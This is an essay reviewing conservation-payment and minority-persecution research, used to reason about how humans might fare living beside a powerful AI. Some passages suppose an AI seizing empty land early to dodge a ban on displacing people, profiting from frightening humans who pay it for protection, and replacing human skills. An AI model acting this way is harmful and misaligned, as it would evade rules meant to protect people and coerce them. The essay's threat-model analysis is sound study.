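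In practice, compensation often falls short of the full loss. *Characterizing conflict between humans and big cats Panthera spp*, a review of earlier research, found the highest success ratios for compensation among the responses it covers. But schemes in India and Botswana suffered from delays, corruption and payments below market value. A tourism-funded scheme in Pakistan for snow leopard attacks worked only when tourism brought in enough money.

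Compensation doesn't seem to have made people in Wisconsin more tolerant of wolves, according to *Paying for Tolerance* (2003), a postal survey of 535 rural residents by Naughton-Treves, Grossberg and Treves. The survey measured tolerance by how many wolves people wanted in the state and how likely they were to shoot one. Respondents still generally approved of the payments. Because it was done only once, the survey can't rule out that the money kept some farmers from becoming more hostile. By 2007 the payments had reached nearly $120,000 a year, a tenth of the state's budget for protecting endangered species.

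Compensation has a better record in southern Kenya, where Maasai herders were spearing and poisoning lions fast enough to threaten the local lion population. In *Efficacy of Two Lion Conservation Programs in Maasailand, Kenya*, Hazzah, Dolrenry and colleagues (2014) used eight years of records of lion killings in four neighbouring areas to assess two programmes. One compensated herders for livestock lost to predators. The other, Lion Guardians, employs Maasai to track lions, warn herders and talk people out of hunts. In three of the four areas, lion killing was lower with the programmes than without them, even under weak assumptions about what would otherwise have happened.

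A second analysis estimated that compensation cut lion killing by 87–91%, and that Lion Guardians cut it by 99%, with or without compensation. For every 100 lions they would otherwise have killed, herders would kill about 9 to 13 under compensation and one under Lion Guardians.

Nobody assigned the programmes at random, and Hazzah and Dolrenry founded Lion Guardians, so an independent test would be valuable. Still, the estimated effects are large, and later counts are consistent with them. Big Life, which runs a compensation programme in Kenya, reports in *A Stark Contrast for Lions* (2015) that communities in the programme killed two lions in 2014, after killing none in the previous three years. People had killed an estimated 34 lions since 2009 in an area without compensation across the border in Tanzania.

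Under the Kenyan scheme, unlike Wisconsin's, anyone who killed a lion faced a fine and their neighbours could lose compensation, so the money depended partly on the lions staying alive. Lion Guardians worked through status as well as pay. *Pastoralism Can Mitigate Biodiversity Loss on Global Rangelands* credits the programme with giving the community a sense of owning the lions.

### Paying for live animals

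In 1996, Sweden stopped compensating indigenous Sámi herders for reindeer killed by wolverines and began paying herding communities for each documented wolverine reproduction (a female with cubs) on their land. The payment does not depend on how many reindeer the wolverines kill. The herders' reindeer graze over such large areas that herders find them hard to protect. In 2002 the state set the rate at 200,000 kronor per reproduction, or about €21,000 at 2015 exchange rates.

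Persson, Rauset and Chapron (2015), in *Paying for an Endangered Predator Leads to Population Recovery*, tested the scheme with data on 95 adult wolverines radio-tracked between 1996 and 2011. Each year, poachers killed about 8% of the females and 21% of the males. This difference is consistent with the payments, since only females can earn the community money. Males might also be easier to kill, so the researchers looked at Norway, where hunting wolverines from the same population is legal. Half the wolverines killed there were male, which suggests that males are not easier to kill.

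In a population model using the observed death rates, the population grew by 6% a year, but it would have shrunk by 3% a year if poachers had killed females as often as males. Documented reproductions in Sweden rose from 57 in 2002 to 125 in 2012. Finland, which has similar reindeer herding but relies on protection laws and compensation for damage, recorded very few reproductions in its herding area.

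There is good evidence that the scheme worked, but the payments may not be the only reason. County staff and herders count reproductions by searching for dens between March and May, when snow and light make poaching easiest. Before 1996, people often dug out dens to kill mothers and their cubs, but nobody reported an attempt at a den between the start of the scheme and 2015. Poachers may have stayed away because the females were worth money or because people searching for dens might see them, and Persson and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. Data from before 1996 were also too poor for a reliable comparison over time.

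The scheme has since run into funding problems. *The Paradox of Success in Conservation Performance Payments* (Pettersson, Persson and Aronsson, 2026) draws on nearly three decades of records from Norrbotten, Sweden's northernmost county, and on interviews with herders and officials. More wolverines kill more reindeer, so the scheme costs more to run as it succeeds. The law requires the state to adjust the payment every year, but according to SLU's *Crisis for Sweden's celebrated model for coexistence between carnivores and reindeer herders* (2026), it stayed at 200,000 kronor for two decades and then rose by only 25,000. Its real value has roughly halved. The University of York's *One of the world's most famous wildlife coexistence schemes falls short* (2026) reports the Sámi Parliament's calculation that the law requires at least 480,000 kronor.

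The same thing can happen to the farmer in the table. If prices double while the payment for a live wolf stays at 10, a farmer who guards the flock loses 8 in sheep and spends 4 on guarding. These costs exceed the payment by 2, so the farmer is better off if the wolf dies.

In the early 2000s, Norrbotten had two-thirds of Sweden's documented wolverine reproductions. It now has less than one-third. That drop exaggerates the county's decline, because the share would have fallen anyway as wolverines spread south, and milder winters have made dens harder to find. The researchers think numbers in the county have gone down, though they can't say by how much. They show that herders no longer trust the state to pay what it owes or to count every wolverine, but not that herders are killing more of the animals.

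Sweden is now moving to a count based on DNA from droppings and urine, and will pay for individual wolverines instead of reproductions. The new count should depend less on snow, and the new payments will make live males worth money too. But Persson warns that females and cubs, on which the population's growth mainly depends, may lose some of their protection.

### Whether legal killing reduces poaching

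Governments often defend the legal killing of predators by arguing that farmers will be less likely to shoot wolves themselves if they know that officials will deal with a wolf that attacks livestock. The United States, Sweden and Finland have all used this argument to defend the killing of protected predators.

Chapron and Treves (2016), in *Blood does not buy goodwill*, tested the claim on wolves in Wisconsin and Michigan. Between 2003 and 2012, federal officials and courts repeatedly gave the two states the power to cull wolves and took it away again, which produced six periods of legal culling in each state. The researchers modelled the population roughly as

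wolves next year = (wolves this year × eʳ) − (γ × wolves culled), with r = β₀ + β₁D.

Here D is the share of the year in which culling was legal, and γ allows each culled wolf to reduce the population by slightly more or less than one. The model accounts for the culled wolves separately, so β₁ measures any further change in growth when culling is legal. If legal culling leads poachers to kill fewer wolves, β₁ should be positive.

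Legal culling probably slowed the growth of wolf populations in Wisconsin and Michigan by more than the number of wolves that officials killed. *Blood does not buy goodwill* put the probability of this extra slowdown at 83%, but the researchers had misaligned two columns of data by a year. Chapron and Treves (2016), in *Correction to 'Blood does not buy goodwill'*, raised the figure to 92%. On the corrected estimates, a year of legal culling lowered the population growth rate (r) from 0.17 to 0.12 in Wisconsin and from 0.15 to 0.10 in Michigan. In Wisconsin, 100 wolves would grow to about 119 in a year without culling and to about 113 in a year with it, before subtracting the wolves that officials killed. Chapron and Treves concluded that poaching caused this difference, perhaps because legal culling made wolves seem less valuable or poaching more acceptable.

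Pepin, Kay and Davis (2017), one of three groups of critics who replied, argued in *Comment on: 'Blood does not buy goodwill'* that the effect was too small and uncertain to matter. Using the original 83%, they estimated an average of 7.8 fewer wolves in each year with the policy, or 1.5% of the population. A model with no policy effect fitted the data just as well. The correction weakens this objection somewhat, since six fewer wolves per hundred after a full year of legal culling wouldn't be trivial. But the corrected range for β₁, −0.12 to 0.02, still includes zero.

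Pepin and colleagues also pointed out that the study had no data on poaching. This is the most serious problem, because the 92% is the probability that growth fell, assuming the model is right, and not the probability that poaching rose.

Growth could have slowed because the wolves were running out of good territory. In *Flawed analysis and unconvincing interpretation*, Olson, Crimmins and colleagues (2017) noted that the wolf population rose throughout the study. Culling was legal in most years after 2003, when there were many wolves, and never before then, when there were fewer, so it is very hard to separate the effect of the policy from the effect of crowding. They also doubted that public attitudes could swing back and forth as quickly as the court rulings did.

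Chapron and Treves (2017), in *Reply to comments by Olson et al. 2017 and Stien 2017*, answered that Wisconsin's minimum wolf count grew from 746 to 866 in the year to April 2016, after all wolf killing became illegal again. Growth of 16% in a population that large is some evidence against the crowding explanation. But it covers only one year, and the wolves may have been refilling territory that earlier public hunting had emptied.

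The third critic, Stien (2017), found in *Blood may buy goodwill* that the result for Wisconsin depended on which other variables the model included. A smaller share of Wisconsin packs had pups in years when culling was legal for longer. When he included this share in the model, the estimated effect of legal culling turned positive, which would mean less poaching. Michigan had no data on pups, so he couldn't repeat the test there. Chapron and Treves replied that other models in Stien's code don't support the link with reproduction. Adjusting for reproduction is also a problem if poachers kill breeding wolves, because packs will then have fewer pups and the adjustment will hide some of the poaching it is meant to reveal.

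Both sides have tried to measure poaching more directly by tracking wolves with radio collars. An earlier study by Olson and others found that illegal killing of collared wolves fell when culling was more available. Chapron and Treves object that the study included only the poaching that people discovered. Poachers can destroy a collar and hide the body, and by one estimate, about half the poaching of Wisconsin wolves goes undetected.

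*Liberalizing the killing of endangered wolves was associated with more disappearances*, published in 2020, therefore looked at collared wolves in Wisconsin and found that more vanished when the rules on killing were looser. A wolf may vanish because its collar's battery died or because it left the state, but it is hard to see why either would happen more often when culling is legal. Later studies of Mexican wolves and red wolves also linked looser rules with more disappearances or illegal killing. Treves is an author of all three studies, so they aren't fully independent of the original paper.

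*Quantifying anthropogenic wolf mortality in relation to hunting regulations and landscape attributes* found no sign that people in North America killed more wolves illegally where hunting was banned. This is evidence against the idea that legal hunting reduces poaching, but it doesn't show that legal hunting causes poaching.

*Evaluating how lethal management affects poaching of Mexican wolves* reports that poaching in Finland was less likely where hunters had legally killed more wolves, but more likely when the government raised the legal limit. The first result may simply mean that fewer wolves were left to poach. A Scandinavian study found that fewer wolves disappeared when hunters legally killed more breeding wolves, but critics dispute its statistics.

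In *Changing the Tolerance of the Intolerant*, Olson and Goethlich (2024) found that in northern Wisconsin, hunters and people with negative or mixed views of wolves were more likely than others to expect to become more tolerant of wolves if the state allowed regulated killing. These respondents may be wrong about themselves, and many of them want the hunt, which gives them a reason to answer this way.

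Researchers have not settled whether legal culling raises poaching, lowers it or makes no difference. The evidence that it increases tolerance is weak, which matters because governments have used that claim to justify killing animals from small populations. The evidence that it raises poaching is somewhat better for collared wolves in the United States, but it depends on indirect measures. The two sides also disagree about how many wolves Wisconsin has. In *Uncertainty and precaution in hunting wolves twice in a year*, Treves (2025) accuses state-funded scientists of relying on undisclosed data, in a dispute with Stauffer, Olson and colleagues (2024) over the 2022 count. More statistical models are unlikely to resolve these disagreements without shared data and a better way to find out what happens to missing wolves.

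### Laws that lead landowners to clear habitat

A strict ban can also backfire, as it did for the red-cockaded woodpecker, which nests in old pines in the American South. The US government classed the bird as endangered until 2024, so until then the Endangered Species Act forbade landowners to kill it or damage its habitat. A colony could stop landowners from cutting their timber, but they could cut the trees before any woodpeckers arrived.

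Suppose a stand of pines is worth 100 if the owner cuts it today, and 120 in today's money if the owner lets it grow for another ten years. If there is a 25% chance that woodpeckers will move in and block the harvest, waiting is worth only 90 on average. The owner does better to cut now, even if they don't mind woodpeckers. The ban heavily penalizes removing the birds once they have arrived, but it doesn't stop the owner from keeping them out by cutting the trees early.

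Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, looked for this behaviour in 1980s records of more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina. Plots closer to known woodpecker colonies were more likely to be cut, and their trees were younger when cut. Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, found that landowners who knew or believed that woodpeckers lived within a mile were 25% more likely to cut. They also tended to clear the whole stand, which leaves no trees for the birds.

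Michael (1998), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act*, found early cutting among timber companies but not among small private owners. This may be because the companies kept closer track of the rules and prices, or because the small owners cared about more than the timber.

The effect also seems to have faded. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in North Carolina in the 1990s. One possible reason is the "safe harbour" agreement, which began there in 1995. According to News From The States, officials count the woodpeckers on a property when its owner joins, and the owner promises to maintain that number. If more birds arrive, the owner may still cut the extra nesting trees after giving 60 days' notice, so officials can try to move the birds. An owner who joins therefore no longer has to fear new arrivals. But nobody has shown that the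 agreements caused the change, and most landowners in the 1990s hadn't signed one.

Lueck and Michael found that the same Act had the opposite effect on public land, reducing logging in national forests in the Pacific Northwest, home of the northern spotted owl. Unlike a private owner, who may lose the value of the trees by waiting, a government forest manager loses no money of their own.

### The European Union's wolves

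Governments can also weaken protection because it has succeeded in increasing a species' numbers. The European Commission estimated that the European Union had about 20,300 wolves in 2023, up from about 11,200 in 2012, and that they killed at least 65,500 farm animals a year. In December 2024, the countries in the Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty, voted to downgrade the wolf from "strictly protected" to "protected". The EU changed its own law to match in June 2025.

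Member states may now allow people to hunt wolves as long as the population stays in good condition, but they may also keep stricter rules. Some already permitted limited killing under exceptions to the old law, so the change is smaller for them.

Governments have until January 2027 to adapt their national laws, and it is too early to tell how the change has affected wolf numbers, livestock losses or poaching. The American studies are a poor guide because Chapron and Treves studied culling by government agents, and people may react differently to a public hunt. Europe could provide a much better test if countries published comparable data on poaching before and after they changed their rules.

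The decision shows that legal penalties for removing animals last only as long as lawmakers want them to. As the wolves recovered, they became more of a burden, and the law protecting them became easier to change because they were no longer scarce.

### Who pays, and what the money depends on

Sweden and the United States both wanted more of an animal than the people living with it would have chosen, and both left much of the cost with those people. A distant public can easily support protection when someone else loses the reindeer or the timber. Spending too little on compensating local people is risky because they are best placed to remove the animal, often without anyone noticing.

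Payments have worked best where people lost money if the animal died. This was true of Sweden's wolverine scheme and partly true of compensation in Kenya, but not in Wisconsin. Three schemes can't establish that this condition caused the better results, especially since Sweden also had people in the field monitoring the animals. In practice, such payments and monitoring go together, because paying for living wolverines requires checking that they are there.

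A ban prevents only the kinds of removal it covers. If a law stopped an AI from moving people off land they already lived on, the AI would have a reason to occupy empty land before anyone could settle there, much as the timber companies cut their pines early. A safe-harbour rule might help by letting the AI reclaim any land beyond an agreed minimum. The AI would then lose little by letting people use the extra land until it needed it. The minimum would have to be large enough for people to live on, because the AI could ask them to leave the rest at 60 days' notice.

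## Minorities that supplied something the majority needed

Human minorities can make themselves more welcome by providing services that the majority lacks, and many have lived this way for centuries. This hasn't reliably kept them safe, and majorities have repeatedly attacked Chinese traders in Indonesia, South Asian traders in East Africa and Jewish moneylenders in Europe. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, Jha (2013) uses the long history of Hindus and Muslims in South Asia to investigate the conditions under which trade does bring lasting peace.

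### Why a competitor who can leave makes a good target

Jha's model has two groups, locals and outsiders, and the only difference between them is that outsiders have better options elsewhere. In every period, each person decides whether to stay in town, whether to produce something to trade, and whether to attack anyone they meet. Some people are strong enough to expect to win a fight. An attacker can seize the victim's property, but the attack destroys some wealth and the victim may leave town.

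Suppose a strong local weaver could seize goods worth 5 from any of three people. Two are rival weavers, one an outsider and one a local, and each takes 3 a year of the strong weaver's business. The third is an outsider who ships the strong weaver's cloth abroad, adding 3 a year to the strong weaver's income. Either outsider would leave after an attack, but the local rival has nowhere better to go. With a discount factor of 0.9, a stream of 3 a year starting next year is worth 27 today.

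| Victim | Goods seized | Effect on the weaver's future income | Gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who weaves | 5 | +27 | 32 |
| Local who weaves | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Outsider who ships cloth | 5 | −27 | −22 |

The outsider who weaves is the best target because an attack removes a competitor as well as bringing in loot. Jha argues that this is why violence in towns where the two groups compete tends to be between ethnic groups rather than classes. Being able to leave protects outsiders if the locals would lose by their departure, but endangers them if the locals would gain. Thompson's humans, who were safer if they could move to a rival AI, were all people whose departure would have been a loss.

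The shipper's protection can fail in several ways. If the weaver could easily learn to ship the cloth, he would no longer lose 27 by attacking, and would gain 5. If hard times cut the weaver's discount factor to 0.5, the future trade would be worth only 3 to him, and he would gain 2 by attacking. He would also gain by attacking if the shipper had grown rich and had 40 to steal. Small minorities often face this last danger because they have little competition and can charge high prices.

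Jha concludes that lasting peace is most likely when the outsiders' service complements local work, when locals can't easily copy or seize whatever makes the service possible, and when there is a peaceful way to share the profits.

### Muslim merchants in Indian Ocean ports

From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslim merchants in India's ports met all these conditions. The Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, had created the world's largest textile market, which was closed to non-Muslims. Hindu merchants couldn't steal a network of pilgrims and trading partners, and building another as large would have cost far too much. On land, Hindu merchants could divide a long route into short stages and run each stage themselves, but most sea routes can't be divided this way. Any Muslim could join the ocean trade, even a recent convert, so the Muslim merchants had to compete with one another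 and local people got better prices.

Zayn-ud-din al-Malibari, a Muslim cleric writing in 1528, found it remarkable that Hindu rulers on the Malabar coast did not oppress Muslims, who made up less than a tenth of the population. He linked this to the prosperity their trade had brought. An Afghan army sacked Somnath, a major Hindu pilgrimage centre, in 1026 and killed many of its inhabitants. Yet in 1262, the authorities of the rebuilt temple granted some of its land to a Muslim merchant so that he would settle in the port next door.

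Jha's riot statistics begin in 1850, about 150 years after Muslims lost their dominance of the ocean trade, so they can be used to test whether the medieval trade left a legacy of peace, but not whether the ports were peaceful at the time. Between 1850 and 1950, about 10% of the former medieval ports had at least one Hindu-Muslim riot, compared with about 40% of other towns. Among 248 towns with complete data, the ports had about a fifth as many riots as towns with similar geography. The ports were also poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, which would usually suggest more violence.

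Muslim merchants might have chosen towns where people were already peaceful. Jha checked this using the location of natural harbours. Medieval ships needed shelter from the monsoon winds, and 81% of the medieval ports were near a likely inlet in the old coastline. Inlets probably had no effect on how tolerant the local people were, so they provide chance variation in which towns became ports. All twelve estimates from this method show less rioting in the ports, but only two are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence for a causal effect is therefore weaker than the simple comparison suggests.

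Medieval ports may have been less likely to have a riot partly because they were on the coast, although Jha's main estimates control for this. In the raw figures, 17% of towns that had a natural harbour but never became medieval ports had a riot, which is closer to the ports' 10% than to the figure for other towns.

Other comparisons support the trade explanation. Silt has closed 13 of the medieval ports to ships, yet they were about as peaceful as the rest, so continuing trade can't explain the result. Towns that were overseas ports in 1907 were no more peaceful than other towns. Towns on inland trade routes, where Hindus could copy the Muslim networks, if anything had slightly more riots than similar towns. In some of Jha's comparisons, towns with a Mughal mint had about twice as many. These towns were rich, but Hindus and Muslims there probably competed for the favour of the same rulers.

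Between 1950 and 1995, the medieval ports still had fewer than half as many riots as similar towns. The legacy made violence rarer but did not prevent it, since most of the ports had at least one riot between 1850 and 1995.

### How the peace outlasted the trade

Jha thinks the ports stayed peaceful because people there had built institutions (organisations and shared norms) that outlasted the trade. Some of these kept the two groups from competing. Craftsmen often took apprentices only from their own community, and in some ports, Hindus who sailed overseas risked losing their caste. Other institutions shared the profits or helped people handle crises. Muslim merchants paid for water projects and even Hindu temples. When a powerful person threatened one religious group, guilds and other organisations arranged boycotts and joint petitions.

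The Bohras, a Muslim trading community descended from Gujarati Hindus who converted in the eleventh century, still have institutions of this kind. Their religious leader influences what work members do, and they tend to run shops in trades that higher-caste Hindus have avoided, such as hardware. One Bohra described a brother who wanted to sell food instead of hardware but gave up when the leader refused permission. Bohra organisations also fund clinics and disaster relief that help non-Bohras.

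Surat, a medieval port where many Bohras live, is less than 140 miles from Ahmadabad and has a similar proportion of Muslims. In Ahmadabad, Hindu and Muslim craftsmen historically competed for patronage. During the Gujarat riots of 2002, Ahmadabad had 24 days of rioting in which more than 324 people died, while a newspaper described Surat as an "oasis of peace".

A 2005 household survey suggests that Surat isn't unique. In districts whose main town was a medieval port, Muslims made up about 18% of the urban population but nearly 40% of small traders. Muslim households there were about as wealthy as non-Muslim ones, while in other urban areas they were poorer. Muslims in the port districts were also seven percentage points less likely to report serious conflict in their neighbourhood than Muslims in other urban areas. These correlations can't show that the institutions caused the peace, but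 they fit Jha's explanation better than one based on tolerant attitudes alone.

Such institutions can maintain the benefit b in the removal rule by steering people into new work that the majority needs. They can also raise the removal cost K, because anyone who attacks a trader may face a boycott. Both effects can continue after the original service has lost its value.

### Blame and need during the Black Death

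The Black Death killed about 40% of Europe's population between 1347 and 1352, and many Christians blamed Jews for it. In September 1348, Jews tortured at Chillon castle in Switzerland confessed to poisoning wells, and the rumour spread along the Rhine. *Negative Shocks and Mass Persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2017) uses data on 124 towns that had a Jewish community and a known death rate from the plague. Fifty-eight of these towns killed or expelled Jews during those years.

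The towns hit worst by the plague were the least likely to persecute their Jews. Each additional percentage point of plague mortality lowered the chance of a persecution by about 0.9 percentage points. On this estimate, a town that lost 20% of its people had about a 65% chance of persecuting its Jews, while a town that lost 60% had about a 29% chance.

There is fairly good evidence that this effect is causal. How hard the plague hit a town depended largely on luck, such as which ship an infected rat boarded, and the worst-hit towns had not been less violent towards Jews beforehand. The plague entered Europe through Messina in Sicily and grew less deadly as it spread, so Jedwab and colleagues predicted each town's death rate in two ways, from its connections to Messina and from the month the plague arrived. Both gave effects at least as large as the simple comparison. However, the effect shrank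 by nearly half and became less certain when they controlled for all 27 town characteristics at once.

They explain the result by two opposing forces. Any outbreak gave people a reason to look for someone to blame. But the more people died, the more a struggling town needed the credit and skills that its remaining Jews could provide. In Aragon, where the plague was severe, King Pedro barred creditors from suing Jews or collecting debts from them for a year, so that Jewish communities could recover.

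If this is right, heavy losses should have protected Jews most where their services were hardest to replace. The data partly support this. The protective effect was stronger where Jews lent money to ordinary people, but not where they lent to the ruler. It was weaker near financial centres such as Florence and Genoa, where Christians also made loans.

The effect was also weaker where people were already inclined to blame Jews. It was weaker near Chillon and the Rhine, and in towns where the plague arrived around Easter, when sermons and plays blamed Jews for the death of Jesus. It disappeared in towns near the sites of the First Crusade's massacres two and a half centuries earlier.

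These differences between towns are much less certain than the main result. The researchers tested about forty characteristics, so a few would probably have seemed to matter by chance. They also warn that these characteristics aren't necessarily causal, since a town with Jewish moneylenders may have been unusual in other ways.

Another possible explanation is that so many people in the worst-hit towns were dead or sick that the rest could not organise a massacre. Jedwab and colleagues reply that a small group with axes and knives was often enough, and that there was plenty of time because the plague typically lasted five months in a town. The effect also remained when they left out the quarter of towns with the most deaths and the quarter with the fewest. Christians may also have stopped blaming Jews when they saw them dying as well. Pope Clement VI argued in September 1348 that these deaths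 showed Jews were not to blame, but 42 of the persecutions in these towns came later. These replies make the rival explanations less likely but do not rule them out.

### When Protestants began to lend money

German cities after the Reformation are a more direct test of what happens when a majority learns to do a minority's work. The Catholic Church forbade Christians to charge interest but tolerated Jewish lenders, and moneylending became the main occupation of German Jews. Some Christians lent money anyway, but Jews dominated the business. After the Reformation began in 1517, Protestant authorities allowed or at least tolerated lending by Christians. Protestants also promoted schooling, which gave more people the skills to compete. In Catholic areas, the ban on interest remained and may have grown stricter.

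Becker and Pascali (2016), in *Religion, Division of Labor and Conflict*, compared killings and expulsions of Jews in 1,298 cities during the two centuries before 1500 with those in the two centuries after. Attacks became rarer overall, but the chance of an attack in a given century fell by 5.2 percentage points less in cities that turned Protestant than in cities that stayed Catholic. This is a large effect, since the average city had a 13% chance of an attack in any one century.

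The two groups of cities had followed similar trends before the Reformation, and the result held with controls for schools, wars and population. This makes it fairly likely that the Reformation caused the change. It is harder to show that competition in lending was the reason, because Martin Luther also urged rulers to burn synagogues and expel all Jews.

Becker and Pascali found that the change was largely confined to cities where Jews had been moneylenders before the Reformation, although Luther had called for the expulsion of Jews whatever their work. This is good but not conclusive evidence for the economic explanation. They acknowledge that Luther also attacked moneylending, so his readers may have directed their anger mainly at cities with Jewish lenders.

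They also used the importance of trade in a city before the Reformation to predict whether the city would have had Jewish lenders. This gives a causal estimate only if trading cities had no other reason to become more hostile to Jews when they turned Protestant.

Jha suggests that something similar happened in Spain, where many Jews converted to Christianity, some of them by force, before Spain expelled the rest in 1492. The converts supplied Spanish rulers with Christian administrators, so the rulers no longer depended on Jews for administrative skills. This was probably only part of the reason for the expulsion.

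### When lenders could no longer forgive debts

Jews in the Russian Empire suffered violence even where nobody had replaced them. Until 1917, the law confined most of them to the Pale of Settlement, in the west of the empire, and barred them from farming in most of it. They made up 11% of the region's population but 92% of its grain traders and 37% of its moneylenders. In *Middleman Minorities and Ethnic Violence*, Grosfeld, Sakalli and Zhuravskaya (2020) divided the Pale into 576 areas and studied when and where pogroms, or mob attacks on Jews, occurred between 1800 and 1927.

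Pogroms came mainly when an economic shock coincided with political turmoil such as a revolution, a defeat in war or the murder of a tsar. The famine of 1891, the worst in the Russian Empire's history, happened in a politically stable period and did not cause ethnic violence. In an average area, the chance of a pogrom was about 0.5% a year. In times of turmoil, a local crop failure added 2.9 percentage points and a sharp rise in grain prices added 3.8.

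The risk of a pogrom also depended on what Jews did for a living. When turmoil, a local crop failure and high grain prices coincided, the estimated chance was 12.5% in places where all the moneylenders and grain traders were Jewish. It was close to zero in places with no Jewish moneylenders and few Jewish grain traders. Having a large share of Jews in other occupations, including trade in goods unrelated to farming, did not raise the risk. This does not fit well with the idea that people simply blamed Jews as a group.

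Grosfeld and colleagues think debt explains the violence. When a harvest failed in otherwise stable times, a lender would often forgive or postpone a peasant's debt to keep the customer. Suppose the lender earns 2 a year from a peasant who owes 10. If the relationship has a 90% chance of continuing each year, the future business is worth 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 18, so forgiving the debt is worthwhile. If turmoil cuts that chance to 50%, the future business is worth only 2, and the lender will demand the money. A peasant who has lost the harvest can't pay and may turn to violence.

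The Black Death study contains weak evidence of the same problem. Heavy plague deaths protected Jews less where the plague arrived in April, May or October, when farmers had to borrow or repay. But April and May also fall in the Easter season, so religious hostility may explain part of the pattern.

Weaker policing doesn't seem to explain the Russian pogroms before 1917. The state still punished rioters during the first two waves, and theft, murder and arson did not follow the same pattern. Law enforcement collapsed after the 1917 revolution, which probably made the violence much worse.

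The effect of the shocks is easier to interpret as causal than the effect of occupations, because neither peasants nor moneylenders controlled the weather or what happened to the tsar. Jews might have become moneylenders more often in places that were already hostile to them. Grosfeld and colleagues found no sign of this in records of earlier anti-Jewish violence and antisemitic books, and comparisons of neighbouring areas gave similar results. They interpret their findings as causal, but they had no equivalent of Jha's harbours to provide chance variation in Jews' occupations. The debt explanation is an inference from when and where the pogroms happened, though historians do describe lenders forgiving debts in bad years.

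### How far usefulness protects

These studies suggest that being useful may protect a minority until others can replace it or seize what makes it useful, and that the protection can last even longer. The German evidence supports the part about replacement, but the Indian ports stayed relatively peaceful for centuries after Muslim merchants lost their advantage.

The Russian evidence is harder to reconcile with this lesson, because pogroms were most likely where the majority depended most heavily on Jewish lenders and traders. The lesson could be made to fit by counting debts as easy to seize, since a debtor who drives away the lender may never have to pay, but if anything an attacker might gain counts as easy to seize, the lesson explains every attack after the fact and predicts very little. A safer conclusion is that being hard to replace lowers the risk of attack when both sides expect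 the relationship to last.

Paying for protection is a poor substitute for that expectation. Jha points out that rulers who took money from rich minorities in Kenya and Indonesia may have had a reason to allow occasional pogroms, to remind the minorities why they were paying. An AI that took payment for leaving humans alone could similarly gain from frightening them.

Skills would probably protect humans only temporarily from an AI that could learn them. Christian converts similarly took over the work of Spain's Jewish administrators. Land and machines would protect humans even less, because an AI could seize them. A network like the one that protected Muslim merchants would be harder to take, but a network of humans is valuable only to someone who wants to deal with humans.

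When their old trade declined, people in the Indian ports found new work that complemented what their neighbours did, such as diamond cutting in Gujarat and pearl diving on the east coast. Humans could do the same only if an AI left some useful work undone, and comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that this work would pay enough to live on.

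## Groups exposed by hard times, weak states or having little to offer

Jewish lenders in medieval Europe were useful to borrowers and to kings, who taxed them heavily and promised to protect them in return. Kings found that promise hardest to keep after bad harvests, when hungry people wanted someone to blame. In contrast, Native Americans, disabled Germans and the isolated peoples of the Amazon lived among or beside stronger people who didn't need their work. The position of these groups is probably the closest human match to that of people living with an AI that can do every job itself.

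### Bad harvests and weak kings

Anderson, Johnson and Koyama (2017), in *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, tested whether cold summers put Jews in danger. They collected records of 821 expulsions and 545 violent attacks, covering 936 European cities between 1100 and 1800. They compared these with scientists' estimates of growing-season temperatures, based on tree rings and other traces.

In an average five-year period, a city with a Jewish community had about a 2% chance of attacking or expelling it. If the previous five years had been one standard deviation colder (about a third of a degree Celsius), the chance rose to between 3% and 3.5%. If the cold lasted fifty years, the chance of at least one attack or expulsion in that time would be between 26% and 30%, instead of about 18%.

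Persecution can't have changed the weather, so the link between them is probably causal, but its size is uncertain. Excluding the expulsions from Spain in 1492 and Portugal in 1497 roughly halves the estimated effect. In yearly data, controlling for conditions across Europe in each year leaves an effect that is not clearly different from zero.

Anderson and colleagues explain the pattern with a ruler who protects Jews because they bring in revenue. Suppose a king collects 3 a year from a Jewish community and spends 1 a year guarding it. With a discount factor of 0.9, his net income of 2 a year, starting next year, is worth 18 today. In a normal year he also gets 2 now, so keeping the community is worth 20 to him, and he won't seize its property for a gain of 10.

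In a famine, holding off the mobs might cost a strong king 6. Keeping the community is then worth 3 − 6 + 18 = 15, which is still more than the 10 he would get from expelling it. If holding off the mobs costs a weak king 20, keeping the community is worth only 1, so he does better to expel the Jews and take their property before the mob does.

The king of France let Jews return in 1315 on condition that they lent money and raised revenue for him, and then harvests failed repeatedly until 1321. In 1320, peasants in a movement called the Shepherds' Crusade attacked royal castles and then Jews across the south. The king protected Jews where he could, but the attackers massacred them where his authority was weak. The historian David Nirenberg argues that the attackers saw the king's taxes on Jews as an indirect tax on Christians. If so, the revenue that led the king to protect Jews also made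 them a target for his opponents.

In the wider data, a degree of cooling also raised the five-year risk more where states were weak or new (by about 4.5 percentage points) than elsewhere (by about 2.2 points). The measure of state strength is crude, based mainly on whether each modern country's territory had its own government and how much of that territory the government ruled. Cities on poor wheat land also seem to have been more dangerous for Jews in cold periods, but that difference was not significant in the stricter analysis. Legal limits on a ruler's power gave Jews no clear protection, which suggests that the ruler's ability to stop a mob mattered more.

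After about 1600, cold weather no longer made persecution more likely. One reason is that Spain and Portugal had no openly Jewish communities left to persecute. As with the extinct birds, a count of persecutions that began in 1600 would therefore make both countries look safe. Better grain markets probably helped too. On the simplest estimate, a degree of cooling raised wheat prices by about 25% before 1600 and by about 7% afterwards.

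Stronger states are another likely reason. England, France, the Dutch Republic and Prussia all readmitted Jews or gave them legal recognition while building up their tax systems or armies. In Germany, persecutions fell from about eight to just over one per thousand years that a city had a Jewish community. In Poland the rate stayed at about three, and the worst massacres of the period took place in Ukraine during a revolt against the Polish state. But tax revenue records are too patchy for a direct test. A VoxEU summary of an earlier version of the study also lists fading prejudice as a possible reason, though antisemitic books and images remained common.

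### Toleration that a ruler can withdraw

*Persecution and Toleration* (Johnson and Koyama, 2019) uses the term "conditional toleration" for an arrangement in which rulers let a religious minority live among the majority on set terms, but could revoke the permission at any time. The minority was therefore exposed even under a ruler strong enough to protect it.

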